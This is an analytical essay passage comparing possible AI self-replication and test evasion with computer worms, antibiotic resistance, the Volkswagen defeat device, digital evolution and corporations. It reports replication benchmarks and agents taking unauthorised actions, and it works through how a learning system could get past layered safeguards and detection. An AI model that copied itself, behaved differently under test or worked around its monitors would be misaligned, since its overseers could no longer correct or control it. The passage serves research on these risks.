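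Computers often stayed vulnerable even after fixes were available. When Slammer spread, fourteen years after the Morris worm, at least 75,000 machines still lacked a free patch. Conficker also used a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the early transition was painful, that attackers had the advantage for a time, and that government action might have reduced the harm. They also expect AI-assisted attacks to pose a real risk to schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies, because these institutions and systems are poorly defended now.

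Luck helped limit the damage from worms, as it did with the ozone layer. Slammer reached most of its victims before anyone could respond, but it carried no destructive code. Surviving a series of mostly harmless worms is therefore limited evidence that a society could withstand destructive ones. The destructive NotPetya cost more than most of the others combined, even though it mainly affected firms connected with one country.

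The argument also concerns misuse by people. It relies on the fact that copies of ordinary malware are all the same, so once defenders understand a worm, patching the flaws it uses stops every copy. If the copies could look for a different flaw, each patch would protect only against the last flaw used. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now wants organisations to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days". Its deputy technical chief acknowledged that none of the advice was new. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view of the remedy, but it is unclear whether a hospital with two IT staff can apply it that quickly.

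### What changes when the program is a language model

Ordinary worms consist of fixed code. Michael Bailey, a professor at Georgia Tech who has studied worms since the early 2000s, told Engadget that Mirai could already run on many kinds of device, but a person had to do some work for each new type of processor. An AI model might do that work itself. In Zhou and Freeman's experiments, a model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Bailey thinks this possibility is new but does not think Anthropic has shown it convincingly. He expects AI to "redistribute" the work of building botnets and change the economics of attack and defence, without producing new kinds of attack.

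Older worms could spread faster than AI models can because they were much smaller. Slammer was 376 bytes long. A model with 9 billion parameters takes up about 4.5 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte per parameter, about 12 million times as much. Sending it over a home connection at 10 megabits a second takes an hour. In that time, an unhindered Slammer would have doubled more than 400 times if there were enough computers to infect. The receiving machine must also be able to run the model, which most cheap devices cannot do alone.

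Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) reports sceptics' argument that models are too large to move around efficiently and that enough computing power would be hard to find. One possible answer is to divide a model among several machines. Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială ar putea ajunge să se copieze singură pe dispozitive conectate* reports that Anthropic ran a model of 26 billion parameters across 15 Android television boxes that cost about $55 each. The whole set cost less than many laptops. But each box holds only a piece of the model, so a second copy would need another 15 boxes. Bailey objects to the word "self-replicating" partly for this reason, since a worm or a virus puts a complete copy on each machine.

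Whether anyone can switch such a system off depends on where the model runs. Many AI agents consist of a small program that sends requests to a model on a developer's servers. Even if such an agent copied the program to a thousand computers, the developer could stop every copy by refusing the requests. Zhou and Freeman emphasise that there would be no central place to shut off an agent that carried its own model, using parameters that anyone can download. The same was true of Slammer and Code Red, so this difficulty would not be new.

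It would probably be slow, with a doubling time of days by Zhou and Freeman's estimate, and this matters a great deal for control. Suppose that people clean or replace each infected machine after an average time *T*, and that without any cleaning the copies would double in time *D*. The number of copies shrinks if

*T* < *D*/ln 2 ≈ 1.4 × *D*

because each copy then tends to disappear before it has produced a successor. For Slammer, people would have had to clean every machine within about 12 seconds. If an AI worm doubled every three days, they would have a little over four. That is feasible for a bank that monitors its network. It is much less so for a television box whose owner has no idea that it is doing anything besides showing films, and whose maker stopped issuing updates the year it was sold. The sum also assumes that a cleaned machine stays clean, which it may not if the copies can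 find another way in.

### Tests of replication by AI models

The British government's AI Security Institute built a set of tests called RepliBench to measure the skills a model would need to copy itself. The tests cover obtaining a model's parameters, obtaining computing power, setting up the copy, and keeping it running. One task is to buy computing time from a cloud provider, and another is to pass the identity checks of a financial service. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of the 20 tasks. By the summer of 2025 two models were above 60 per cent.

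The institute nonetheless judged the models "unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". The tasks were simplified, and the models did best on the early stages, such as getting money and computing power, and worst on setting up a copy and maintaining access to it. To replicate, an agent must also complete every stage in sequence without anyone noticing. If it had a 60 per cent chance at each of four independent stages, its chance of completing all four would be 0.6⁴, or about 13 per cent. If it could try 20 times, its chance of succeeding at least once would be about 94 per cent. But about 17 of those attempts would fail, and each failure would give somebody an opportunity to catch it, so its success depends heavily on how closely people are watching.

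Palisade Research, an American organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reported a much higher figure in May 2026. The agents succeeded 81 per cent of the time, according to Live in the Future, a little-known website that reviewed the experiment. The conditions were extremely favourable. The researchers told the agents to replicate and let every command run without human review. The targets had hardware good enough to run the model and a weakness that a competent administrator would have fixed. The result shows that an agent can copy itself when the difficult parts of the real task are missing.

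Anthropic's study of October 2026 tested smaller models and cheaper devices. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a more capable Chinese model, completed the whole sequence, as did stronger models. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* notes that the tests left out some security steps. In the experiment closest to a spreading worm, Mediafax reports, one model directed the spread of a different model to all eight available machines on a virtual network in four out of five runs. This wasn't strictly self-replication, because the model wasn't copying itself.

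Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models would match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate, and that small models capable of spreading might follow soon after. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, told Engadget that he would have guessed the summer of 2027. Ciaran Martin, who used to run the National Cyber Security Centre, called the study interesting but said it had "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Anthropic sells AI models, so it benefits if people believe they are powerful, although it is less obvious why it would want them to seem dangerous. Geo News quoted Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, as telling reporters that the likelihood was unknown, "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed". The tests don't settle the question, because none took place on a live internet with defenders.

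The AI Security Institute's verdict on real-world success is also dated, because it rested partly on what models could do in 2025, and they have quickly become better at breaking into networks since then. In a later evaluation described by Infosecurity Magazine, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in, in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, had failed every time. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, and the simulation did not show whether the models could evade a capable security team. Breaking in is only part of replication, but Palisade and Anthropic had made that part easy, a simplification that now matters less for the best models.

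### Whether copying could start without an author

Every worm described here had a human author who meant it to spread, though Morris's spread far more than he expected. The AI experiments are similar. Somebody told the agents in Palisade's test to replicate, and a criminal who gave a model the same instruction would be responsible for the result, as Morris was. The damage might be greater than that of any earlier worm, but it would not support premise 2, because the goal would have come from the criminal.

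A model could also start to copy itself without being told to. An agent that expected to be shut down in the middle of a long task would have a reason to leave a copy running elsewhere to finish it. By the time of its trends report, the AI Security Institute had found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. This is somewhat reassuring about the models of 2025, but models that could hardly complete the later stages of replication had little to gain from trying. In July 2026, according to the institute's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of 122 runs of a single cyber test took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, so good behaviour in older models is weak evidence about newer ones.

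Convincing evidence would have to come from an agent given an unrelated task and instructions that didn't mention copying. If it copied its own parameters to a machine outside its operators' control, did so again when they rephrased the task, and kept the copy running after they told it to stop, it would be doing something neither Slammer nor Conficker did.

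## Systems that adapt to the people trying to control them

The Slammer worm could not look for a new flaw once administrators had patched the old one, but other hazards change in response to attempts to control them. Bacteria do this without foresight, while a tax evader works out what the inspectors will do next. One way to tell these cases apart is whether the people responding to the hazard need to keep their plans secret, as tax inspectors do.

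In the usual pressure test for a boiler, an inspector fills it with cold water, raises the pressure well above the working level and looks for leaks. A cracked plate will leak even if the inspector announced the date and method a year ahead, because the boiler can't adapt to the test. But the owner can use the notice to hide a problem. Some nineteenth-century owners hung extra weights on the safety valve to get more power, and an owner who knew the inspection date could take them off that morning and put them back in the afternoon.

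### Bacteria

Suppose an infected wound contains a billion bacteria, and random copying errors have made one in a hundred million of them resistant to an antibiotic. The drug kills all but ten. If the immune system doesn't kill those ten and they double every hour, there will be a billion again after about 27 hours, nearly all resistant. The drug removed the resistant bacteria's competitors, but no single bacterium adjusted to it. Bacteria can also pass resistance genes to one another, sometimes between species.

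The American geneticists Joshua and Esther Lederberg showed in 1952 that resistant bacteria arise before exposure to the drug. They grew colonies on a plate without any drug, pressed velvet onto it, and used the velvet to stamp copies of the pattern onto plates containing streptomycin. The few colonies that survived grew in the same places on each copy, so resistant cells must already have been in those places on the original, drug-free plate.

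Bacteria can adapt only to a drug that is already killing them, not to a hospital's plan to change antibiotics. This blind adaptation still does enormous damage. *Antimicrobial Resistance in Pediatric Infections*, a medical review, gives the main results of the latest worldwide estimate, *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, published in *The Lancet* in 2024. In 2021 resistance directly caused about 1.14 million deaths, meaning that those patients would have lived if the drugs had worked on their infections. A resistant infection played some part in about 4.71 million deaths. On current trends, the direct toll would reach 1.91 million a year by 2050.

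La Nouvelle Tribune's *Antibiotiques* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the World Health Organization was still using the study's forecast of 39 million deaths caused directly by resistance between 2025 and 2050. It also reports that deaths linked to resistance among children under five fell from 488,000 in 1990 to 193,000 in 2021, thanks to vaccination and better prevention of infection. These measures work without overcoming resistance, because a child who never catches an infection doesn't need the drug. Among people over 70, deaths rose by 90 per cent.

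### The Volkswagen emissions software

To sell a car in the United States, a manufacturer has to show that the car meets emissions limits on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets it drive in place. The test follows a published schedule of speeds, so car makers know the speeds in advance. According to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, Volkswagen engineers realised in 2006 that they could not design a diesel engine that both met the new American limit on nitrogen oxides and appealed to enough customers. Instead, they wrote software that recognised the schedule, ran the emissions controls properly during the test and cut them back on the road.

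Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States. On the road, those with 2.0-litre engines emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and those with 3.0-litre engines up to nine times, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The company admitted to 11 million such cars worldwide, according to iDNES.cz's *V Mnichově začal další soud ohledně emisního skandálu dieselgate*.

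The cheating came to light because researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary roads rather than in a laboratory. Their results, published in March 2014, showed that the two cars with the Volkswagen software had emitted up to about 40 times the permitted amount. Regulators spent well over a year asking why. Volkswagen employees blamed driving patterns and technical faults, and offered repairs that they knew would not address the cause. On 19 August 2015 one employee disobeyed instructions and told Californian officials that the cars treated their exhaust differently during laboratory tests. The company admitted the deception two weeks later.

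People devised the strategy for fooling the car's inspectors, according to the facts that Volkswagen accepted in its plea agreement with the Department of Justice. In May 2006 an engineer warned colleagues by email that the function, an idea borrowed from Audi, was "pure" cheating on the test cycle and unfit for the American cars in that form. Others objected that autumn. In November, after a briefing on the software, a supervisor told the team to continue and, in substance, not to get caught. IAV, an engineering firm that helped write the software, also pleaded guilty. Its plea agreement lists the names that people at the two companies used for the software, including "acoustic function" and "cycle beating".

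The events of 2012 are even better evidence that the car itself had no strategy. Some of the cars were breaking down, and engineers suspected that the software was leaving them in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. A car that was trying to fool inspectors would have had reason to leave test mode once the inspectors were gone. The software kept applying its rule until people rewrote it. They made the cars start in road mode and added a check on the angle of the steering wheel, which nobody turns during a test on rollers. They installed the new version during routine maintenance and told customers it was an improvement.

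Courts have treated the case as a crime committed by people. A German court convicted four former managers in May 2025, and the judge traced the key decision to three men at a 2006 meeting, according to Matussek's *Four ex-VW managers convicted in Germany over diesel scandal*. Matussek put the cost to the company at more than €33 billion. The four verdicts are under appeal. *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess* reports that another trial, with six defendants, opened in November 2026 and that two of the defense lawyers rejected the charges on the first day.

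### If no person had chosen the strategy

Suppose Volkswagen's engineers had trained an engine controller by reinforcement learning instead of writing the rule themselves. Suppose also that they rewarded it for power, fuel economy and clean exhaust, but measured the exhaust only on test rollers. The steering wheel never turns there, so the controller could learn to clean the exhaust only when the wheel is still. The car would then pass the test and pollute on the road without anyone having decided to cheat, and perhaps without anyone knowing.

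*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes how a researcher, Ofria, studied evolution with small self-copying programs and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation appeared, his system tested the mutant in isolation and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then started rising again. The test always used the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to recognise them and stop copying, so faster mutants escaped deletion.

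Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. Certain tasks sped up the programs' copying, and the programs evolved to do those tasks only some of the time, so a fast mutant had a fair chance of looking slow during its test. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates in the main population and deleting any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

So a system can evade a test without foresight, and without anyone designing it to. Ofria's programs adapted through selection, as the bacteria did. Only the programs that happened to stop copying during the test survived.

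If a controller had learned to cheat in this way, the exhaust would have been just as dirty, and the researchers from West Virginia would have found the problem just as easily. The cars would probably still have been illegal, because the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibition of defeat devices* (2013) bans any new car with a defeat device, and the definition depends mainly on whether part of the design weakens the emissions controls in normal driving without a good technical reason. But there would have been no incriminating email and no employee with a guilty conscience. Volkswagen would have been telling the truth when it declared that its cars were clean "to the best of" its "information and belief". Prosecutors could hardly have charged anyone with conspiracy, and the threat of prison can't deter a controller, though it might make engineers check what they had trained. But nobody would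 have spent over a year lying to the regulators, and the company's own engineers could have helped find the cause.

The regulators' remedy would work in either case. A week after the agency accused Volkswagen, Bunker (2015) told manufacturers in *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing* to expect extra tests under any conditions that might reasonably occur in normal driving. The later settlement also required Volkswagen to measure cars in use with portable equipment of the kind used to catch it. Like Ofria's final repair, this remedy replaces a special test with measurements of ordinary behaviour.

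Bunker's letter also illustrates that strategic adaptation involves anticipating how one will be tested. A controller that had learned to monitor the steering wheel couldn't read the letter, and would go on monitoring the wheel until somebody retrained it. Engineers could read the letter and change their plans the same afternoon, before the agency had tested any cars in the new way. An AI agent can read such a letter too, so AI models that recognise tests may be doing more than reacting to a familiar cue.

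### Accidents and opponents

Safety engineers traditionally guard against hazards such as earthquakes, thunderstorms and stray particles that upset computer chips, which occur at rates "beyond mortal control", in the words of *Schneider on Security*. Lightning does not strike a power station more often because its roof is weak, so engineers can estimate how often something will go wrong and add spare parts or thicker walls until the remaining risk is acceptable. Security engineers have to assume that an attacker will study the building, find the weak roof and come in through it.

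*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates the difference between random errors and deliberate tampering with a message sent over a noisy line. In a very simple version, Alice orders her bank to pay £250 and adds a check digit, the last digit of 2 + 5 + 0, which is 7. If noise turns the 2 into a 9, the digits add up to 14, so the check digit should be 4 and the bank rejects the order. A thief who changes 250 to 950 will also change the 7 to a 4. To stop the thief, Alice has to calculate the check with a secret key that only she and the bank know.

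In *Programming Satan's Computer*, the Cambridge computer scientists Ross Anderson and Roger Needham call the ordinary problem programming Murphy's computer, after the law that whatever can go wrong will. Security engineers have to program Satan's computer, which gives answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". The paper describes a big British bank that stored each customer's PIN on the card in encrypted form, so that cash machines could check it while the bank's main computers were busy. Nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A criminal with a card-writing machine put someone else's account number on his own card, typed his own PIN and withdrew the other person's money, then taught others to do the same. Accidental damage to a card would have been very unlikely to have that effect.

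Satellite television companies had similar trouble. When a customer stopped paying, the company broadcast a command for the decoder to disable the customer's card. Hackers replaced a chip in the decoder with one that blocked this command. A safety engineer would have estimated how often bad weather garbles the signal and found the result reassuring, but that estimate would not have covered deliberate blocking.

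Lin and colleagues define safety as protection from unintended harm and security as protection from deliberate attack. They put misaligned objectives under safety because nobody intends the harm. That is a sensible description of where the fault comes from, but a misaligned AI system fits this division badly. If the system searches for gaps in its safeguards, check digits and spare parts, which protect against accidental faults, won't be enough, and its operators will need the methods that banks use against thieves.

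### A million attempts on three safeguards

Suppose a chemical plant has three safeguards against a leak, and each fails in 1 of 100 dangerous situations. If they fail independently, all three fail together in

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

of those situations. A plant that met one such situation a day would wait about 2,700 years, on average, for a joint failure.

A system that can produce situations for itself need not wait. If it tries a million of them, the chance that at least one gets past all three safeguards is

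1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/*e* ≈ 63%

At a thousand attempts a second, that takes less than 17 minutes. No cleverness is involved, only a large number of attempts.

This calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently and never change, that each attempt meets a new, randomly chosen situation, and that a failed attempt has no consequences for the system and teaches it nothing. But safeguards often share a weakness. If a power cut or a common software bug disables all three in 1 of 1,000 situations, joint failures are about a thousand times as frequent, and a thousand attempts give the same 63 per cent chance.

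Learning from failures helps the system even more. A lock with three dials of 100 numbers each has a million combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right number, a burglar needs at most 300 tries. Similarly, a system that can tell which safeguard stopped it and keep whatever got it past the others needs about 100 attempts for each safeguard, or 300 altogether.

Tuberculosis bacteria can adapt to the drugs used to treat them. A diseased lung may contain hundreds of millions of bacteria, so a few are likely to resist any one drug. In the first large British trial of streptomycin, in the 1940s, the bacteria became resistant in most of the patients whose bacteria were tested. Bacteria that resist two unrelated drugs by chance are much rarer, so doctors now give several drugs at once. If doctors gave them one after another, the bacteria could evolve resistance to each in turn, without any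 foresight.

Detection changes the sums completely. Let *s* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *d* the chance that people notice a failed one and stop the system for good. With no limit on the number of attempts, the chance that it succeeds before anyone stops it is

*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *d*)

If a system tries whole situations at random, *s* is 1 in a million. If it gets past the three safeguards one at a time, *s* is 1 in 100 at each stage, and the result must be cubed because the system has to succeed at all three (assuming that only a failed attempt at a stage can expose it).

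| Chance that people catch a failed attempt | Success by random attempts | Success one safeguard at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 75% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% | 13% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.001% | 0.08% |

A system that relies on huge numbers of random attempts makes so many mistakes that even poor detection defeats it. To control a system that learns, people have to catch a much larger share of its failures, stop every copy of it when they catch one, and leave it nowhere to practise. Volkswagen's engineers, for example, could rehearse the official test in private as often as they liked, without regulators seeing the failed attempts.

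### Earlier machines that predicted people

People have always adapted strategically to those who check on them, and organisations do too. Volkswagen supervisors, for example, approved a script for a meeting with regulators. When older machines appeared to adapt in this way, a person had usually supplied the strategy. Some malware, for instance, stays dormant on a security researcher's computer because its author programmed it to recognise such computers.

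Game-playing programs are the best counterexample. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, chose its moves by examining his possible replies. AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself, and no human wrote its strategies. Both fit the definition of strategic adaptation, since they changed their behaviour according to what an opponent was likely to do. But people had given them the aim of winning, and they represented the opponent only as a source of legal moves. Neither had any representation of the engineers who ran it, and AlphaZero's training included no information that they could switch it off in the middle of a game.

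## Companies and bureaucracies as agents made of people

Organisations are a promising place to look for an exception to premise 1, the claim that no earlier technology pursued anything. People design companies for a purpose, and Ellul would have counted the result as technique. Unlike AlphaZero, a company's managers know who could shut it down, and they can hire lawyers and lobbyists to prevent it. But if everything a company does comes down to what its managers or owners want, it is just an elaborate instrument, so to be an exception it would need goals that are not simply theirs.

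### Decisions that no member supports

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that some organisations are agents in their own right. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List defines an agent as something that represents how things are and how it would like them to be, and can act accordingly. A supermarket chain does this with its stock records, sales targets and lorries. Economists explain a firm's prices by treating it as a single player that wants profit. List thinks that if the best explanation of something's behaviour requires treating it as an agent, we have provisional grounds to believe it is one. Physicists believe in electromagnetic fields for the same reason, because their best explanations require them. The pedestrians on a street don't qualify as an agent, because treating them as one explains nothing.

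A sceptic can reply that "the firm wants profit" is shorthand for what its managers want. List and Pettit's answer relies on a voting problem called the discursive dilemma. In an example from Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, three judges must decide whether to give a defendant a retrial. The law requires one if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if the defendant was forced to confess.

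| | Inadmissible evidence? | Forced confession? | Retrial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judge B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge C | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

Each judge is consistent, but a majority rejects each ground for a retrial and a majority still wants one. If the court votes on the outcome, it orders a retrial but cannot give a reason that most of the judges accept. If it votes on the grounds, it refuses the retrial, although two of the three judges think the defendant should have one.

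When a decision depends on three conditions, a group can even do something that every member opposes. Suppose the three directors of a mining company agree to buy a mine only if the ore is rich, the price is fair and the local government is stable. Each director doubts a different condition and accepts the other two, so all three would vote against buying. But each condition passes by two votes to one, so a board that votes on the conditions separately buys the mine. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that when questions are logically connected, no procedure can guarantee consistent answers if it treats all members alike and settles every question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question.

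One objection is that members can anticipate the outcome and vote strategically. If the judges vote on the grounds, Judge A can get her retrial by pretending to believe that the confession was forced. Anyone who treats the court as a single mind will miss this strategy. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports an empirical test and concludes that the dilemma shows only that people expect more consistency from a person than from a majority vote, not that the attitudes of groups differ from those of their members. That difference in expectations is a problem for whoever designs the voting rules.

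This objection weakens the case for group minds, but the mining company still bought a mine that none of its directors wanted. That single purchase is far from enough to show that the company has a goal.

List also suggests that a group agent is a kind of AI system that runs on "social" hardware instead of electronics. Yet he writes in the same paper that AI systems which make important decisions on their own are artefacts acting as real decision-makers, "perhaps for the first time in human history". If companies are artificial agents, artefacts began doing this centuries ago. List does identify an important difference, which is that a company can act only if some of its members act, whereas an AI system may run without people once they have built and started it.

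### How organisations drift from their purpose

Even an organisation with a clear purpose has to pursue it through people who have purposes of their own. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. The principal wants a job done, and the "agent", in the older sense of the word, is a person who acts on the principal's behalf, such as a manager who runs a company for its shareholders. The manager knows more about the work than the shareholders do and wants slightly different things.

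Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, analysed what this costs. Suppose a manager would like a grander office, which is worth *b* to him and costs the company *c*. If he owns a fraction *α* of the company, he bears only *αc* of the cost, so he orders the office whenever

*b* > *αc*

Suppose a manager wants a new office that costs £100,000 but is worth only £20,000 to him. He would not buy it if he owned the whole company, but with 5 per cent of the shares he bears only £5,000 of the cost, so he buys it. The shareholders can pay for closer supervision, and the manager can pay for audits to reassure them, but some waste remains because stopping all of it would cost more than it saved. Jensen and Meckling call the total cost of the supervision, the audits and the remaining waste "agency costs". Giving the manager more shares also reduces waste. With 25 per cent, he would bear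 £25,000 of the cost and keep his old office.

In *Bureaucracy* (1921), the German sociologist Max Weber described modern administration as a hierarchy of trained, full-time officials who have fixed duties, follow general rules and keep written files. He thought it outperformed older ways of governing much as machines outperform handwork, and that this made it very hard to dismantle. Officials have trained for one specialised job and depend on the salary, and the public depends on their services. Anyone who seizes power depends on them too, and Weber remarked that an invading army need only replace the people at the top.

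In one English version of Weber's text, an office continues to exist after "having fulfilled its task". The 1968 translation, reprinted in *Theoretical Genealogies*, makes only the much weaker claim that someone will always fill a vacancy. It also includes Weber's view that officials have sure instincts for keeping their own power. He wrote that "reasons of state" are often vague and that officials' interests decide doubtful cases.

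The American sociologist Robert Merton (1957), in *Social Theory and Social Structure*, explained how officials can lose sight of a purpose without being selfish. A bureaucracy needs people who follow rules reliably, so it trains and promotes them to care about rules more strongly than the work requires, much as an engineer builds a bridge to hold more than its expected load. Officials come to value the rules for their own sake. They then apply a rule even to cases its writers never imagined, where following it defeats its purpose. Merton calls this the displacement of goals.

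His example is Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen applied for American citizenship, which required five years' continuous residence. The naturalisation bureau ruled that he had broken his residence by going to Antarctica, although he had gone on an American ship with an American expedition. Officials had learned a rule that served its purpose in the usual cases, as the CoinRun agent had learned to run to the right, although the officials could have explained what their rule was for.

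Merton also describes behavior closer to strategy. Officials who feel slighted by a newly elected chief may withhold information so that he blunders, or bring him more documents than he can sign, let alone read. Nobody gave them the goal of defeating their chief, and they pursue it by predicting what he will do, which is unsurprising because they are human beings.

### The East India Company

On 31 December 1600, Elizabeth I granted a monopoly on English trade with Asia to a group of London merchants who wanted spices. Later charters allowed their company to raise troops and make war on non-Christian rulers, but for a century and a half it remained mainly a trading firm with a few fortified ports.

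In 1757 Robert Clive, who commanded the East India Company's troops in Bengal, defeated the province's ruler at Plassey after secretly promising the throne to one of the ruler's generals. Clive personally received £234,000. After the company won another victory, the Mughal emperor granted it the right in 1765 to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces in return for a fixed yearly payment. The company, whose shareholders had invested in trading pepper and cloth, now taxed at least twenty million people.

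The directors in London had not planned this, and they often told their employees to avoid wars, which were expensive. A letter took about six months to reach India, so getting an answer could take a year. Junior employees earned very little and lived on private trade and presents from Indian rulers. They also profited from conquests that the company paid for. In Jensen and Meckling's terms, the employees' *α* was close to zero. Jensen and Meckling open their paper by quoting Adam Smith, who wrote that "negligence and profusion" must always prevail in the management of such companies.

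The rains failed in 1769, and famine followed in 1770. Warren Hastings, who became governor of Bengal two years later, thought at least a third of the inhabitants had died. The usual estimate of ten million deaths comes from his figure, though some historians believe the true number was far lower. The company spent little on relief and went on collecting the land tax. Hastings told the directors that it had raised more in 1771 than in 1768, because officials had "violently kept up" the revenue. They did this partly by charging surviving villagers for the taxes of neighbours who had died or fled.

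Parliament had so far been content to share the proceeds. From 1767 the company paid the government £400,000 a year, and many members owned its shares. In 1772 the company ran out of money and asked for a loan. Ministers lent it £1.4 million and attached conditions in the Regulating Act of 1773. The company had to show ministers its correspondence from India, its officials could no longer accept presents, and Hastings, now governor-general, had to govern with a council of four who could outvote him. Three of the four arrived from London already hostile to him and outvoted him for two years, until one of them died.

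A bill to put the company under commissioners chosen by Parliament failed in 1783, after George III let the lords know that he would treat any who voted for it as an enemy. The India Act of 1784 instead set up a board of ministers who could read and rewrite the directors' orders. The act also declared conquest "repugnant to the wish, the honour and policy" of the nation. Richard Wellesley, governor-general from 1798 to 1805, then conquered a large part of southern and central India. The House of Commons impeached Hastings, but the Lords acquitted him in 1795 after a seven-year trial.

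Parliament had more power over the company through the charter, which came up for renewal every twenty years, than through its instructions. In 1813 Parliament ended the company's monopoly on trade with India. In 1833 it made the company stop trading altogether, but the company continued to govern India and paid its shareholders 10.5 per cent a year out of Indian taxes. In 1853 Parliament opened the company's civil service to competitive examination, so the directors could no longer give jobs to their friends' sons.

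In 1857 most of the Indian regiments in the company's Bengal army rebelled or were disarmed by officers who feared they would rebel. British forces put down the rebellion with great brutality, and in 1858 Parliament transferred the company's territory, army and staff to the Crown. The philosopher John Stuart Mill, who had worked for the company since he was seventeen, wrote its petition against the change. The company was dissolved in 1874.

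The first serious attempt to control the company came 85 years before the last. The company gave way because it needed Parliament's money and a new charter, and because its own soldiers revolted. Its subjects gained less than its critics had hoped, because the Parliament that could control the company answered to British voters. The Crown kept the land tax and most of the officials, as Weber would have expected, and famine killed millions more Indians in the 1870s.

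Thompson's (2025) economic model in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* helps explain the timing. A powerful AI chooses whether to trade with people or steal from them, and they then choose whether to punish it. They punish only when the cost of punishing, *C*, is less than the cost of leaving the theft unpunished, *H*. An AI that foresees punishment will trade, as long as trading leaves it better off than being caught. In 1767, punishing the East India Company would have cost the government a large income. By 1772 that income was shrinking and the company was begging for a loan, so *C* had fallen.

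Thompson also argues that an AI too strong to punish may still spare people, because it lives on what they produce. If it is patient enough, it will take only part of their output, as a sensible autocrat does. The company was in a similar position in Bengal, yet it taxed a starving population. His model allows for this because it requires patience. The company's officials hoped to go home rich within a few years, and its shareholders could sell at any time. But the famine suggests that an organisation's long-term interest protects nobody if the people acting for it don't share it.

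The company fits premise 1, but only because people were directing it. It looks like an exception because it kept expanding for a century despite its directors' protests and an Act of Parliament, and found new pretexts when old ones failed. But each war had someone like Clive or Wellesley behind it, with a fortune or a reputation to make. People in Calcutta were using the organisation for ends that people in London rejected.

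### Companies as slow AIs

The science-fiction writer Charlie Stross has called corporations "slow AIs". *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* (O'Reilly, 2023) develops the idea with Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, in which an AI running a paperclip factory is told to make as many paperclips as possible, so it takes over the world's resources and removes the people in its way. O'Reilly, who runs a technology publisher, thinks we have already built such machines and told them to maximise profit. People are supposed to be in control, but companies pay their executives and directors in shares and options, so the overseers have "the same reward function as the machine". Paying managers in shares is meant to stop them spending company money on themselves, for example on grand offices, but on this view it is part of the problem because it aligns them only with shareholders. One of his examples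 is Purdue Pharma, which marketed the opioid OxyContin as non-addictive and lobbied successfully to limit warnings about its risks.

Some people conclude that corporations are the real danger. Others point out that corporations have made the world much richer and expect misaligned superintelligence to be equally tolerable. Both conclusions depend on how similar companies and AI systems are.

Companies are better than any individual at work that people can divide up, such as designing an airliner, but they are much less impressive at strategy. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on their moves over the internet. Adding people improves a group's best idea only slowly. If the quality of people's ideas follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, the best idea from ten people will average about 115, from a hundred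 about 125, and from a thousand about 132. Even these gains assume that the ideas are independent and that the boss recognises the best one.

Critics of the comparison also point out that companies are limited because they are slow, can't redesign their own intelligence, rely on staff who can refuse orders, and face equally capable rivals. AI agents in late 2026 share some of these limits.

A company can do more in a week by adding staff, but people still have to make every decision, often through several committees, so even slow-moving governments have time to react. AI agents already do much of their work without this limit. They read and write far faster than people and can act many times before anyone checks, although they still have to wait for slow programs and for any approvals their operators require.

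A company can reorganise its departments, but it can't redesign its employees' brains. An AI agent at work usually can't change its own parameters either. However, developers use agents to write code and run experiments for later models, so AI systems now help design their successors. People still set the direction of this research, so the difference from companies is only partial.

People's ability to refuse is an important check on the organizations they work for. A Volkswagen employee disobeyed instructions and told regulators about the emissions software, and Indian soldiers brought down the East India Company. Even a tobacco company consists of people who would object to a plan that killed their own children. When an AI agent delegates work to copies of itself, the copies have the same parameters and no families to protect. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, which may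 stop a criminal from using one. This training offers much less protection against a fault in the model itself, because every copy is likely to have the same fault.

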